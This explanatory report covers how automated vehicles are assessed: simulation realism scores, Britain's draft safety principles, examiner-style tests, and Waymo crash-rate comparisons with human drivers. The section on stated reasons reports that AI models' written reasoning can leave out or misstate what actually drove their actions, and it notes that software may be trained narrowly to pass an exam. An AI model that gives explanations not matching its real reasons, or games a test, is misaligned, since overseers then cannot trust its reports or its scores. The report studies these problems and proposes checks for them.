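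The European regulation of 2022 for fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show what their simulation can do, how accurate and correct it is, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits its purpose. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists simulation credibility among the subjects of the new UN guidance. Betschinske and colleagues rate replacing road driving with long virtual drives as not yet ready to use, though they describe their ratings as subjective.

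Simulators are most useful for events too dangerous or rare to stage, but engineers cannot check those simulations directly against real tests. They have to infer the simulator's accuracy from events they can stage. This inference is fairly strong for braking, because the same tyre physics applies to both kinds of event. It is much weaker for how people behave, because a dummy on a test track moves along a rail whatever the car does. Even a perfect match between track and simulator does not show whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

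### Simulated people

The simplest way to put people into a simulator is to replay recordings of them. Their behaviour is realistic until the automated car does something the recorded car did not. If the recorded driver waited for a pedestrian but the automated car drives on, the replayed pedestrian will walk into the side of the car. Testers therefore need simulated road users who respond to the car, but each of these is an imperfect model of human judgement.

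The gaps also affect importance sampling, because the p in the formula is an assumption about how often real people behave in a certain way. If drivers actually make very tight cut-ins three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the earlier example is three in 100,000, but the simulation will still give an estimate of one in 100,000. Running it for longer makes that estimate more precise but does not correct it.

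The best-known measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users (Lu, Zhu and Wang, *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, 2026). It does this 32 times for each scene (*RLFTSim*, 2026). The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how probable the real recording is, judging by the simulated versions. It compares speeds and accelerations, distances and times to collision, and positions relative to the edge of the road (*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*).

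*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a realism score of 0.653 for SUMO, an established simulator that uses hand-written driving rules. Simulators that learn from recordings score higher. Lu and colleagues list about 0.79 for SMART-R1, one of the strongest on the 2025 version of the test, which differs slightly from earlier versions because it also counts running red lights. The scores are useful mainly for ranking simulators, and 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of the behaviour is realistic.

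Ranking simulated drivers by realism can mislead a safety tester. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares simulated drivers that copied 52 days of human driving with others that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitators scored higher for realism, at 0.755 against 0.725 for the better of the self-taught groups, but they had more collisions and completed fewer of their journeys. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates of 5.5% and 4.7% for two learned simulators with realism scores of about 0.76. These rates cover only a few seconds of driving, whereas real drivers usually go years between collisions. When an automated car crashes in such traffic, an engineer has to find out whether the car or the simulated driver was at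 fault.

Wang and colleagues trace some of this to the recordings. A driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car could not see, so the data contain the braking without its cause. A model trained on them learns to stop for no reason. The team trained a second network to assess whether each simulated action made sense in the whole scene, and used it to steer the simulator away from actions that did not. This cut collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2%.

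The correction has a drawback when an officer directs traffic. The second network learned from automatic labels that treat breaking a traffic rule as abnormal, so it would presumably discourage simulated drivers from crossing on red when an officer waves them through, even though a competent driver should cross.

Lu and colleagues let testers adjust simulated drivers, for example by making them faster or more cautious. Developers can then test whether a car copes with a range of human behaviour, which is safer than relying on a single model of an average driver. Lu and colleagues warn that engineers must check whether the adjusted behaviour is physically plausible, because a simulated driver can score well on the chosen measure for the wrong reason. For example, it might avoid collisions by hardly moving.

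Testers would also need a simulated officer. A real officer who sees a car hesitate will probably wave harder, point at it, or walk over to the window, and a good driver uses that second signal to work out what the first one meant. The challenge's score doesn't measure gestures, so a simulated officer who repeated the same wave for all eight seconds could score as well as one who changed the signal when the car hesitated.

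## Examining the system as a driving examiner would

A driving examiner sits beside a candidate for about 40 minutes, watches how the candidate handles whatever happens on the road, and compares the driving with a list of competencies. This requires no catalogue of scenarios. If a police officer is directing traffic, the examiner can judge the candidate's response without anyone having measured the angles of the officer's arm. Britain and the Netherlands are both adapting this practice to automated vehicles. Its weakness is that a short drive contains very little of what a driver will ever have to do, so the examiner has to infer how the candidate would handle the rest.

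### Britain's ten principles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers may authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide that decision, and the UK government published a draft on 17 June 2026. According to *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, an earlier call for evidence, the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) will consider the statement when authorising vehicles, as will the regulator that supervises them afterwards.

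Officials had asked in 2025 what careful and competent driving consists of, and no clear definition emerged. Most people who replied listed things that such a driver does, including anticipating hazards, driving smoothly and understanding hand signals. When officials asked what an even better driver would do, many of the answers were the same. The draft therefore treats the standard as a set of behaviours that an assessor can look for. Officials found five themes in the answers and wrote at least one principle for each, then added others that apply only to machines or to road safety as a whole. The draft does not assign every principle to a theme, but they fit roughly like this:

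| Theme | What the vehicle should do (number of the principle) |
|---|---|
| Obeying traffic rules | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions (1) |
| Vehicle control | Stay smooth and stable, even in unexpected events (2) |
| Hazard anticipation, perception and reaction | Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively (3) |
| Adaptability to road conditions | Adjust its driving to the road and the weather (4) |
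| Interaction with other road users | Behave predictably (5), take particular care around those most at risk (7), and interact safely with emergency services (8) |
| Road safety overall | Improve safety for all, with no disproportionate rise in risk for any group (6) |
| Specific to automated vehicles | Operate only within its design limits (9) and suit the territory where it drives (10) |

The eighth principle covers the officer at the junction, since it includes detecting instructions from emergency services and "other authorised officials" and responding to them safely. But it doesn't define a safe response. If a car stays at the red light while the officer waves it on, nobody gets hurt, and the manufacturer could argue that the car responded safely. An assessor who disagreed would need to decide how long a careful and competent driver would have waited.

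The sixth principle covers a problem that standards counting only total risk can miss. A fleet that made its passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe could have a better overall record than human drivers but might still breach this principle. The tenth principle affects the reference drivers that companies build. If a company compares its vehicle with human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A model fitted to American near-crashes would need further justification.

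The draft has no numerical target. One respondent and one workshop participant had suggested requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The government rejected this for several reasons. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, so there would be too little data for a statistically meaningful result in the short to medium term. Collision rates vary between kinds of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Crash figures also become available only after the vehicles are on the road, too late to inform the decision on whether to let them drive.

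A rough calculation supports the first reason. About 90 people are killed or seriously injured on British roads for every billion vehicle miles. Suppose a pilot fleet of 100 cars drives 40,000 miles per car in a year, or four million miles in total. If the fleet were as dangerous as average traffic, it would be expected to cause about 0.36 such casualties, with roughly a 70% chance of causing none. Ministers would therefore learn almost nothing about the risk of serious harm from a first year without any.

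These are good reasons not to make a crash rate a condition of entry, but they weaken as fleets grow. The Act separately requires ministers to monitor the fleet's performance and report on it every year, so outcomes will still count after entry.

Until those figures arrive, the government is relying on its view that if a vehicle shows behaviour consistent with careful and competent driving, such vehicles will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The consultation paper cites no study that tests this inference.

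ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published on 10 September, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements, which are roughly what the call for evidence failed to produce. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published its response to the consultation.

### What the examiner looks for

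The VCA and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, have drawn up behavioural competencies for automated vehicles by adapting the framework that driving examiners use. The agencies intend to use these competencies first for pilot schemes without a safety driver, and expect them to support full authorisation later.

The agency's test for would-be examiners gives a good idea of what such a list contains. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* describes a drive of about 45 minutes on various roads, during which the applicant finds the way independently for part of the route and carries out one reversing manoeuvre. The assessor rates 12 competencies, including use of the controls, mirrors and signals, lane discipline, bends, junctions, separation distance, speed, and "awareness/anticipation and planning". Drivers should act in good time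 rather than "at the last moment", and approach hazards at a controlled speed without being overcautious or holding up other traffic.

Under that last requirement, an examiner would mark down an automated car that crept through every junction, a failure that crash tests miss because the car might never hit anything. The list also covers driving before a conflict begins, such as slowing for parked vans, which testers cannot assess with the reference drivers used in collision tests.

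Some of the competencies are hard to apply to a machine, however. An examiner watches a candidate's head and eyes to see whether they check the mirrors, because looking is evidence that they know what is behind them. An automated car has cameras facing in every direction all the time, so it doesn't need to look, and the examiner can't tell from its movements whether the software has correctly interpreted the images. When a human candidate passes a cyclist, the examiner can tell whether they saw her and judged the gap safe or never noticed her. The examiner can't tell this about an automated car, because its driving looks the same in both cases.

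Examiners also have discretion. A learner in Britain can pass with up to 15 minor driving faults but fails for a single serious or dangerous one, and the examiner decides which kind each fault was. According to DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, examiners train to a uniform standard set by the Chief Driving Examiner, and supervisors check how they apply it. The marking sheet has a box for responding to traffic controllers, but few candidates encounter one, so examiners usually pass people without having seen them do this.

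For a vehicle, this kind of examination is only part of the evidence. In the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), assessors audit the organisation's processes, review the safety case, and check the applicant's evidence with spot tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The behavioural competencies support these three main elements of the assessment. A developer therefore cannot qualify a pilot vehicle with one good drive or with documents alone.

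### A driving licence for the car

The Dutch have been working on a similar idea for longer. In 2018 Cora van Nieuwenhuizen, then the infrastructure minister, promised a driving licence "not for the driver – but for the car itself!", according to slides from the vehicle authority RDW. RDW normally assesses vehicles, and the CBR tests drivers. A self-driving car falls under both, and the magazine Compact reported that RDW was working with the CBR and others on a licensing framework for vehicles.

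RDW has since applied the idea to automated lane-keeping systems. Its assessors compare the system with a driver qualified to train as an examiner, using categories that draw on several human driving standards.

But a skilled driver's performance still has to be made measurable. TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024) describes the Dutch research organisation's work on this with RDW. Esra van Dam, who led the technical work, asked exactly what "competent and careful" means and how to measure it. The project used TNO's StreetWise method, which extracts scenarios from driving data, estimates how complete and representative they are, and derives test cases from them. The Dutch assessment therefore combines an examiner's standard with a scenario database, and has the advantages and limits of such databases.

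*Towards Autonomous Driving* (Vroegop, 2024) contrasts two ways of assessing a vehicle. The first checks it against a list of technical requirements and accepts it if the calculations are right. The second starts from the people who have to live with the technology and requires the vehicle's behaviour to be understandable, predictable and explainable. Vroegop, a senior adviser at RDW, told his audience of engineers that no method for assessing AI in vehicles existed yet and that RDW was developing one.

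Lane keeping is also the easiest function to examine this way, because the system drives only on motorways and can hand difficult situations to the person in the driving seat. In an afternoon, an examiner can see a large share of what it will ever do, but would see a far smaller share for a system that drives in cities.

### Two tests from Michigan

An independent examiner would also need a way to deal with rare events. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for this purpose. Most of the team work at the University of Michigan, and some had earlier developed the dense learning method for finding dangerous moments in simulated traffic. The team defines behavioural safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from the way a vehicle responds to and interacts with traffic, even when all its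 parts are working. Both tests treat the vehicle as a black box, so the examiner needs no access to its software.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It covers basic skills such as following another car and dealing with a cut-in, each in several cases of increasing risk. In the hardest cases, other vehicles behave aggressively. The result of each run is either a crash or no crash.

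The Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle in simulated traffic with no fixed script and estimates how often it crashes:

crash rate = Σ P(x) × P(crash | x), summed over every x

Here x is a sequence of traffic events, P(x) is its probability in ordinary traffic, and P(crash | x) is the probability that the vehicle crashes during that sequence. The simulator estimates this sum by importance sampling.

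In a competency test, the dangerous cut-in happens no matter how the car was driving beforehand, so the test measures only the car's response. In free traffic, a car that doesn't linger in other drivers' blind spots will face fewer cut-ins and have a lower crash rate. The free-traffic test also counts crashes between other vehicles, so a car gets a worse result if it brakes so hard that the traffic behind it collides.

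The team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and at the university's Mcity test track. In the first version of the study, from 2025, the system passed six of the 14 competency scenarios. In simulated traffic, it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the average human rate. The researchers also found several kinds of failure they had not known about.

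These results show that the tests can identify a weak system. Distinguishing a good robotaxi from a slightly better one is much harder. Data from only one system also can't show whether vehicles that do better in the competency test crash less in traffic. Finding out would require competency test results and crash records for many systems, or for many versions of one.

Liu and colleagues justify testing ordinary skills partly by citing a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes were not preceded by unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most driving also happens under ordinary conditions. If 98% of miles were ordinary and 90% of crashes happened on them, the unusual miles would be more than five times as dangerous. Their better reason is that modern driving software can fail unpredictably, even on routine trips, so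 an examiner can't assume that it has mastered the basics.

A car that stayed still through the officer's signals until she knocked on the window would pass both tests, despite the second one's name, as long as nobody hit it.

### What a licence would permit

A driving licence also limits what its holder may do. A car licence, for example, doesn't entitle someone to drive a bus. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), from American defence research, proposes similar limits for military systems, with each licensed for specified missions in specified settings. A licence would rest on a set of "dependability cases", which extend the safety case to other qualities such as security and effectiveness.

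Tate and colleagues give the example of a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights and has trouble in high winds near tall obstacles. Its first licence might permit flights only in light winds over flat ground. One extension could then allow stronger winds and another could allow obstacles, but neither would allow both. A general licence would come last. Systems that continue to learn would need periodic recertification, and Tate and colleagues warn that testing them may never end.

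Step-by-step permission suits hazards that an operator can check beforehand. The drone's crew can measure the wind before take-off. A robotaxi operator can start on quiet streets in daylight, but it cannot ensure that its cars won't encounter police officers there.

The proposal also needs what software testers call an oracle, an independent standard for deciding whether the behaviour was correct. Engineers can write one for airspeed, such as staying within 3% of the target. For a whole mission, the oracle has to be a model of what the system should do, which again requires the missing description of judgement. A driving test avoids this problem because the examiner is the oracle. She can recognise a sensible response to the officer without being able to write down the rule, which is probably the best argument for including an experienced human in the assessment.

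In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues make a different case, suggesting that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers trusted riding in automated vehicles. A driving exam could plausibly help, since most people know what passing one involves, while few have read a safety case. But people who hear that a car has passed its test may also suppose that it can do everything a licensed driver can, including things that nobody examined.

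### Why a short exam works for people

The driving test is a very small sample of a person's driving. If one trip in 10,000 involves an officer directing traffic, and a test covers about as much road as three trips, about three candidates in 10,000 will meet one. Society accepts this because an examiner who watches someone wait for a pedestrian and give a cyclist room can reasonably assume a great deal that the test doesn't show. The candidate grew up among other people and fears injury, as earlier candidates did, so the test need only check what the candidate may still lack, mainly control of the car and knowledge of the road.

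Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that when no single outcome defines an ability, testers must support their interpretation of the scores with several kinds of evidence. Testers might check whether people with high scores do better later, whether different tests of the same ability agree, and whether scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes.

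The human driving test does only moderately well by these standards. In 1999, Baughan and Simpson reported on 366 British learners who took the practical test twice within a short time. Only 64% got the same result both times, and about half would have done so by chance. Drivers also keep learning after they pass. Daniel Mayhew, Herb Simpson and Anita Pak found in 2003 that the crash rate of new Canadian drivers fell by about 40% between their first and seventh months of driving.

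Hazard perception tests have better evidence behind them. Britain introduced one in 2002. Candidates watch video clips filmed from a driver's seat and click when they see a hazard developing, and earlier clicks earn more points. Wells, Tong and colleagues followed large groups of new drivers for the British government and reported in 2008 that those who had taken the test had about 11% fewer crashes on public roads for which they accepted some blame, not counting low-speed crashes. In Queensland, Mark Horswill, Andrew Hill and Mark Wetton (2015) compared licence candidates' test results with their crash records. Those who failed were 25% more likely (confidence interval 6% to 48%) to crash while driving forwards in the following year, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove.

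A person's score from a few minutes of clicking on hazards in videos weakly predicts real crashes. This is probably because several skills improve together with experience. Someone who spots a hazard early has usually also learned where to look, what a child on the pavement might do, and when to ease off the accelerator, so the score indirectly reflects those skills too.

A machine may detect hazards early without understanding them. In a hazard perception test, a car with lidar might detect a child stepping off the kerb sooner than any candidate could click, and get full marks, without having learned that a child often follows a football into the road. Early detection is a sign of understanding in people because they rarely manage it otherwise. Similarly, a pupil who multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly in a maths exam can be trusted to split a restaurant bill, but a pocket calculator's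 correct answer isn't evidence that it knows what a bill is.

The correlation between score and crashes holds for human drivers, but somebody would have to establish it again for machines. An examiner who sees a person handle a busy roundabout can normally skip a quiet one, but skipping it would have been a mistake with most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested.

A developer can also train its software for the exam. Human candidates practise on the test routes too, but most of what they learn there is useful elsewhere. Software trained thousands of times on the official clips or route may have learned details that help only on the test. Examiners would have to keep part of the test secret and change it often.

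Machines do have some advantages as candidates. They don't get nervous. An examiner can test one for a thousand hours, or give it the same scene repeatedly, changing one detail each time. Copies with the same hardware and software are much more alike than two people, so one examination can cover a whole fleet until the next update.

These advantages suggest that a test for machines should concentrate on abilities that people share and machines may lack, whereas human tests concentrate on what varies between people, such as how early they notice a hazard. An examiner could stage the paired situations from the task analysis at a real junction, with colleagues playing the officer and the newspaper seller. If the car responded correctly to each, and kept doing so with different people, clothes and junctions, the examiner would have some reason to think that it recognised authority and intention.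 The examiner would still need to check the fleet's record to see whether a high score also meant fewer blocked junctions later.

### Whether stated reasons help

DVSA explains that applicants for the examiner's job in Britain have to talk through about five minutes of their drive, describing what they observe, how they prioritise risks and how they plan to respond. This commentary helps the assessor understand why a driver did something, which the driving alone may not show. A driver who slows down near a school may have seen a child between two cars, or she may just have happened to lift her foot.

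Some driving models now also produce a commentary. In 2024, Wayve presented LINGO-2, which drives and describes its actions in ordinary language. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, generates a short chain of causes before it outputs a path for the car. If these statements reflected the real causes of the car's actions, an examiner could learn from a single encounter whether the car moved off because the officer waved or because the car ahead moved.

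The evidence so far is discouraging. In 2025, Xurui Song and colleagues trained driving models to reason in words before planning a route. Planning scores fell sharply when the researchers removed information about the car's own motion and its directions, but barely changed when they removed the reasoning. They suggested that the reasoning was mostly a by-product of training rather than a step that led to the plan.

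Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues found a related problem the same year when they put questions about driving scenes to 12 models that take in images and text. The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or missing, apparently by relying on general knowledge and hints in the question. A fluent answer about a pedestrian at the kerb is therefore weak evidence that the model detected one in the image.

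Nvidia reported more encouraging results. Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that output only a path, so training a model to reason can improve its driving. Further training with rewards made the reasoning 37% more consistent with the action. But consistency is not enough for an examiner, because an explanation can match the action and still be false. For example, a model could go because the neighbouring cars are moving, but give the officer's wave as the reason.

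The written reasoning of a general-purpose language model can leave out something that influenced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. That model is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may report their reasons more faithfully, but an authority would need evidence of this for the particular driving system it was examining.

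An examiner can test a stated reason by changing the thing it refers to. Suppose a car moves off on red and its commentary gives an officer's wave as the reason. The examiner replays the scene in simulation with the officer removed and the other traffic unchanged. If the car still goes, the officer was not the deciding factor. If it waits, the examiner can put the officer back with her arms at her sides to find out whether the wave mattered or only the uniform. Engineers can also edit the written reason and see whether the car's path changes. These checks take more work than reading the commentary, but the commentary helps the examiner choose which ones to run.

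Authorities disagree about how much of this belongs in the examination. Vroegop listed explainable behaviour as one requirement for automated driving. The UK government considered a principle on explainability but left it out of the draft because it judged that other parts of the regulatory framework could deal with it better. Under the draft principles, a car that responded correctly to the officer would not have to give a reason.

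## Comparing crash records with human drivers

A fleet's crash record covers all its driving on the road, far more than the few hours an examiner sees. To compare the fleet with human drivers, researchers divide crashes by miles for each group and see which rate is lower. This comparison requires a very large number of miles and a human crash rate from the same kind of driving.

### How many miles a claim needs

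Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are so rare. Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance that the fleet drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm reaches about 3. A fleet with no deaths in m miles can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that

r < 3 / m

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

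The test distance required depends on the death rate for human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives one death per 74 million miles for the United States and one per 192 million for the United Kingdom. The same test would take 222 million miles in the United States and 576 million in the United Kingdom.

A fleet exactly as safe as the drivers in the RAND calculation would also probably fail the test. It would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

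Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. Suppose human drivers would have N deaths over some distance and the fleet is really 20% safer. The saving of 0.2N has to stand out from random variation in the fleet's own count, which is about √(0.8N). At 95% confidence, that requires

0.2N = 1.645 × √(0.8N), so N ≈ 54

At the rate RAND used, human drivers cover about 5 billion miles for every 54 deaths.

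Software engineers had met this obstacle earlier. In the early 1990s Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, considered flight software that may fail only once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing that software meets this limit takes three billion hours of running without failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that a program that has run for t hours without failure, with no other evidence in its favour, has only about an even chance of lasting another t hours. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, regrets that the RAND paper mentions neither pair, but thinks its calculations still hold.

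The mathematics still holds, but fleets have grown. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the RAND distance. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. Waymo does not list deaths separately and accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison.

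Injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so useful results come sooner. Suppose a fleet has two serious crashes over a distance in which matched human drivers would have had ten. The ratio is 0.2, an apparent reduction of 80%. But under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the exact 95% confidence interval for the average behind a count of two is 0.24 to 7.22. Dividing by ten gives a ratio between about 0.02 and 0.72. The fleet is very probably safer than the drivers, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 28% to 98%. Uncertainty in the human figure of ten widens the range further.

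### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and the data behind its crash rates. Researchers have used three kinds of records to compare its cars with human drivers.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) used police records in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They sorted crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles into 11 types and calculated human rates from state crash and mileage data. Waymo applies much the same method to newer figures on its website.

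The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles. People make these claims when they think the other vehicle owes them compensation, so the claims reflect responsibility better than a count of all crashes, and they don't depend on whether the police attended. Based on Swiss Re's records, human drivers would be expected to have 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over that distance, while Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims.

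The most independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. As IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They counted crashes that set off an airbag, but not those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

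| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability claims | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
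| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% fewer |

The percentages differ partly because the studies measured different things. Waymo still did far better than human drivers in an insurer's claims, police records and crash reports sorted by an outside institute. Only a large error common to all three would reverse that result.

The 95% figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 55 crashes, which implies that it had about three where human drivers would have had 58. The Poisson limits for a count of three give a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

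Results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', also from a small sample.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Up to June 2026, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 for the human benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A cautious car can do little about a driver who runs into it while it waits at a light, although it can avoid braking unexpectedly.

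These counts include every crash in which the car made contact with someone, whoever was at fault. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries (case reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). Crashes like this also happen to human drivers, so counting them for both is fair and avoids arguments about blame.

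### How a benchmark is built and goes wrong

A human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads and in similar conditions to the fleet's. Koopman and Widen give an example of a misleading, unmatched comparison, in which a new vehicle drives on empty city streets in good weather, while the average human driver has a 12-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow, on dangerous rural roads or while drunk. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate by a factor of about five.

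Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so the company also weights the human rates by where its cars drive:

benchmark = Σ (share of the fleet's miles in area i × human crash rate in area i), summed over every i

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their citywide average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre should instead be compared with 5.2, the human average for that mix of driving. If the fleet has four crashes per million miles, its rate is 43% higher than the citywide average but 23% lower than the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

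The matched figure is clearly the right one, but it depends heavily on the weighting. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo estimates a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes in an earlier period. These outcomes are too different to compare directly, though the choice of streets may explain some of the gap. The mileage data are also annual averages, so the benchmark cannot account for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night.

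Unreported crashes are a larger problem. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property, but robotaxi companies must report even crashes with an alleged minor injury. Waymo therefore divides the human rate for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments because no good estimate of underreporting exists, so human drivers probably look slightly better on those measures than they are.

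Mismatched units can cause a larger error. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, across 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing it with the rate of crashes would make a fleet that crashes exactly as often as human drivers look almost 80% more dangerous.

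The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters, as it does for the legal standard. Waymo compares itself with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. In the earlier invented example of impaired driving, the average crash rate was 1.45 times the rate for sober drivers. On that assumption, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74% below that of sober drivers, or about 62% below if its correction for unreported crashes were also wrong. Alcohol is a bigger factor in serious crashes, so the adjustment for them should be larger.

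A passenger might prefer to know how a robotaxi compares with a taxi. In a Bloomberg article quoted by Fortune (2026), David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. IIHS's later study weakens that argument when the comparison is with human drivers in general. But professional drivers may well be better than average, and no public data set gives both their crashes and their mileage.

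Part of a robotaxi's safety advantage may come from the car rather than its computer driver. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". If a company adds automatic emergency braking and a mediocre computer driver to a car, the combination may still have fewer crashes than older cars without the braking, and the overall crash rate doesn't show the harm the computer driver does. They cite work by Noah Goodall, which estimated that early users of one supervised automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off, although both figures were much better than the national average.

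The insurance study partly tests whether Waymo has fewer claims because its cars are newer. Against only cars from 2018 to 2021, Waymo's reduction in claims fell from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for injury. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, unless their buyers drive worse than others, which seems unlikely.

Empty cars could also make the record look better than it should, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Counting airbag deployments avoids this problem, since Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats cannot explain much of the result.

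Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that made no contact. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash isn't counted against the robotaxi, just as it wouldn't be against a human driver who braked the same way. The omission is fair if robotaxis and people provoke such crashes equally often, but nobody has shown that they do.

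#### Software that changes during the count

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software. The company pools the data from all of them because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes for a firm result, and it points out that researchers have long pooled data on different makers' emergency brakes. Pooling works for estimating the service's safety so far, but it is a poor way to judge the version on the road today.

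If a faulty update had raised the rate of serious crashes to the human level for the last 10 million miles, it would have added about two crashes at Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. The total would be five instead of three, and the overall reduction would still be 91%, even though the current software was no better than an average driver.

Shared software also weakens the assumption that crashes are independent. Koopman and Widen warn that a defective update, a power cut that disables traffic lights or an overloaded phone network could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone could intervene. The Poisson limits don't account for such clusters, and a long record with few crashes gives little assurance against a failure that affects a thousand cars in one evening.

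### Tesla and the other operators

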